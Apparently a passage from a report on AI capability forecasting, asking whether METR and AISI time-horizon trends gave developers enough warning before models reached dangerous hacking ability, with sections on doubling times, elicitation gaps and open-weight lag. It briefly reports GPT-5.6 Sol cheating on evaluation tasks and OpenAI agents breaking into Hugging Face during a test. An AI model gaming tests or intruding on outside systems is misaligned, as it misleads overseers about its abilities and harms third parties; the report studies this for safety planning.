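METR's November figure is slower than its January figure for models since 2024, but the two are based on different tasks, so this doesn't show that progress slowed. The choice of tasks affects the results a good deal. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the rest were estimated.

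In the example, a developer that relied on AISI's estimate from before the revision would have expected five months of warning and got less than two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon clearly exceeded even the faster revised trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of faster growth. The 4.7-month doubling time also came from tests with a small computing budget. AISI found a 60% steeper trend with a larger budget. If that applied here, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months and the example would leave no warning.

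Progress may be speeding up at individual companies too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of Anthropic's gain, but had no decisive evidence. Benchmark points do not convert neatly into doublings, but if the four-month doubling time also shrank by a factor of 1.9, it would be 2.1 months. A model could then cross the threshold almost a month before the test meant to raise the alert.

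### Doublings are not all the same size

The formula treats each doubling as an equal step, which is only roughly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

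This affects earlier models more than current ones. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes on METR's revised tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by early 2025, so some of the fast growth in between came from passing through the short horizons, where doublings are easier. Fithian found the relationship close to regular above 30 minutes, so doublings are a fairer unit for current models. Few of the tasks are long enough to test whether this holds at the horizons of late 2026.

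### A score can hide more than a doubling

A developer also has to know its model's current capabilities, and the evidence on this is weaker than the evidence on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons of individual models changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

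In the example, a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months changes the warning by 11 days. An error of a factor of 2.3 is equal to 1.2 doublings, or more than four months. Some of that error would be harmless if it shifted the alert and the threshold together, but it would matter if the developer had set the threshold another way, such as from expert opinion about real attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme illustration. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and 71 hours when it discarded the cheating runs. Since

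log₂(71 / 11.3) ≈ 2.7

the change of scoring rule is worth about 2.7 doublings, or more than nine months of progress at the latest rate. The alert and the threshold in the example are only two doublings apart, so a model could be below the alert under one rule and beyond the threshold under the other. METR trusted neither number, and nobody should read the 2.7 as Sol's real elicitation gap. But the uncertainty is just as large without the dispute over cheating. The 95% interval around the lower estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours, which is exactly three doublings.

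Well-informed forecasters have also underestimated how quickly capabilities would improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model was then at about five hours. The forecast was already above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within two months, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

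Cotra's range has proved more accurate than her central guess. She gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon above roughly 40 hours, and by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week. The fast end of her range was about right, so a developer that planned for the middle would have started late.

### How long did the responses take?

OpenAI needed 27 days to go from its alarm about Astra to a release. The month in the worked example would have been enough, with a few days to spare, but the 18 days implied by METR's latest doubling time would not. Developers spent longer preparing for Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, though they may have fitted the work to a release date and could perhaps have worked faster.

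A developer facing its first dangerous model in a new field would also probably need more than Astra's 27 days, because OpenAI already had safeguards to build on. It had strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February, and for Astra it mostly extended them, for example by training the model to refuse more reliably and giving its monitors more context from earlier conversations. Even so, some of the response took longer than 27 days, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

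With a doubling time of 3.6 months, testing every month instead of every three would add two months to the warning in the example. Closing the elicitation gap would add 3.6 months. Setting the alert one doubling lower would add the same amount, but would cause more false alarms. The larger gain from better elicitation supports Anthropic's reasons for testing less often in 2024, but only if the better tests close the gap. If they don't, the warning in the example would come more than two months late with the six-month interval Anthropic chose.

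The public waits longer than the developers do. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, 31 days after Anthropic announced the model. METR warns that it may skip releases for lack of capacity, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that exceeded AISI's hacking trend, so anyone relying on METR's chart would have missed an important data point.

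### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

A developer's safeguards protect the public only while nobody else offers the same ability without them. Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download their files and remove their restrictions. Hospitals, banks and software maintainers therefore have until an open-weight model catches up with the first dangerous model, which gives them longer than the company that built that first model.

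For a comparison in July 2026, Epoch AI used estimates from AISI and Irregular that placed GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. The two Claude models had come out four to seven months earlier. Barry later found a similar lag for the next version, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's own hacking index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

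Open-weight models are often closer to proprietary ones in general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a trend to METR's data and put the lag at about 4.4 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long after the first public proprietary model with the same score on a general index each open-weight model came out.

| Comparison | Ability | Lag |
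|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GLM 5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, fit to METR's data | Mostly software | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, DeepSeek-R1 | General | 130 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

If a developer has one month before its own model becomes dangerous, as in the worked example, and open-weight models follow four to seven months later, defenders elsewhere have five to eight months from the first alert. They get all of that time only if the developer tells them at once. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company keeps a model in-house for some weeks before release, open-weight models lag further behind than public dates suggest, but outsiders can't use the extra weeks if they don't know the model exists.

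Open models' lag behind closed ones may be shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That estimate is probably at the low end, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and its growth rate for closed models is slower than METR's own recent estimates.

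Past lags are also an uncertain guide to a model that broke the trend. If the usual lag of four to seven months applied, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, counting from its announcement, but Epoch AI warned that nobody could tell whether it would apply. By December, Amazon Ergo had matched Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, on the general index that Raschka used. Ergo may still be worse at hacking than Mythos 5, because open-weight models have trailed further in hacking than in general ability, and Fable 5's filters may have lowered its score on the index.

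Rival companies can catch up sooner than expected. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. The article appeared four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, when GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos in that ability. Anthropic's estimate was less wrong than this suggests, because its partners had a stronger version of Mythos Preview than some testers did. A second closed model with restricted access also shortens the leader's head start without making the ability widely available.

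### Was it enough?

There is a reasonable case that the warning was enough. Developers raised safeguards as a precaution for five models in 2025 and 2026, and they had warned the public weeks or months before each release except that of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Some stronger protections were in place for all five models on the day customers got them, though critics disputed whether OpenAI had installed everything it was supposed to for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI cites its June 2025 biology warning as an earlier case in which it used its framework to guide a move to stronger safeguards, and the dates support that.

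The trends were also useful. The doubling time still holds after reanalysis, and Epoch AI pointed to benchmarks published before the Hugging Face intrusion that suggested models were capable of it. A short warning is also less serious for a company willing to postpone its release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available.

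This argument works best for misuse by customers. It is much weaker against a sudden jump, because the formula assumes steady growth. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. With a jump of that size, instead of having one month of warning, the developer would find that the threshold had been crossed six months before anyone expected it. To allow for such a jump at METR's latest doubling time, the developer in the example would have to lower its alert by about two more doublings, from 10 hours to roughly 2.6. So many models would then set off the alert that staff might stop taking it seriously.

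Delaying a release also does not protect a company from dangers that arise while it is using or testing a model internally. Anthropic's staff were apparently using Mythos Preview before most of its hacking tests were run, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In both cases the ability existed before the company had a usable measurement of it, so the warning time for internal risks was zero or less.

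The warnings left enough time before public release in most of the known cases, partly because developers were willing to hold models back. They did not leave enough time before use inside the companies in the two most serious cases of 2026. It is hard to say how far either finding applies to other models, because the table omits unreported misses.
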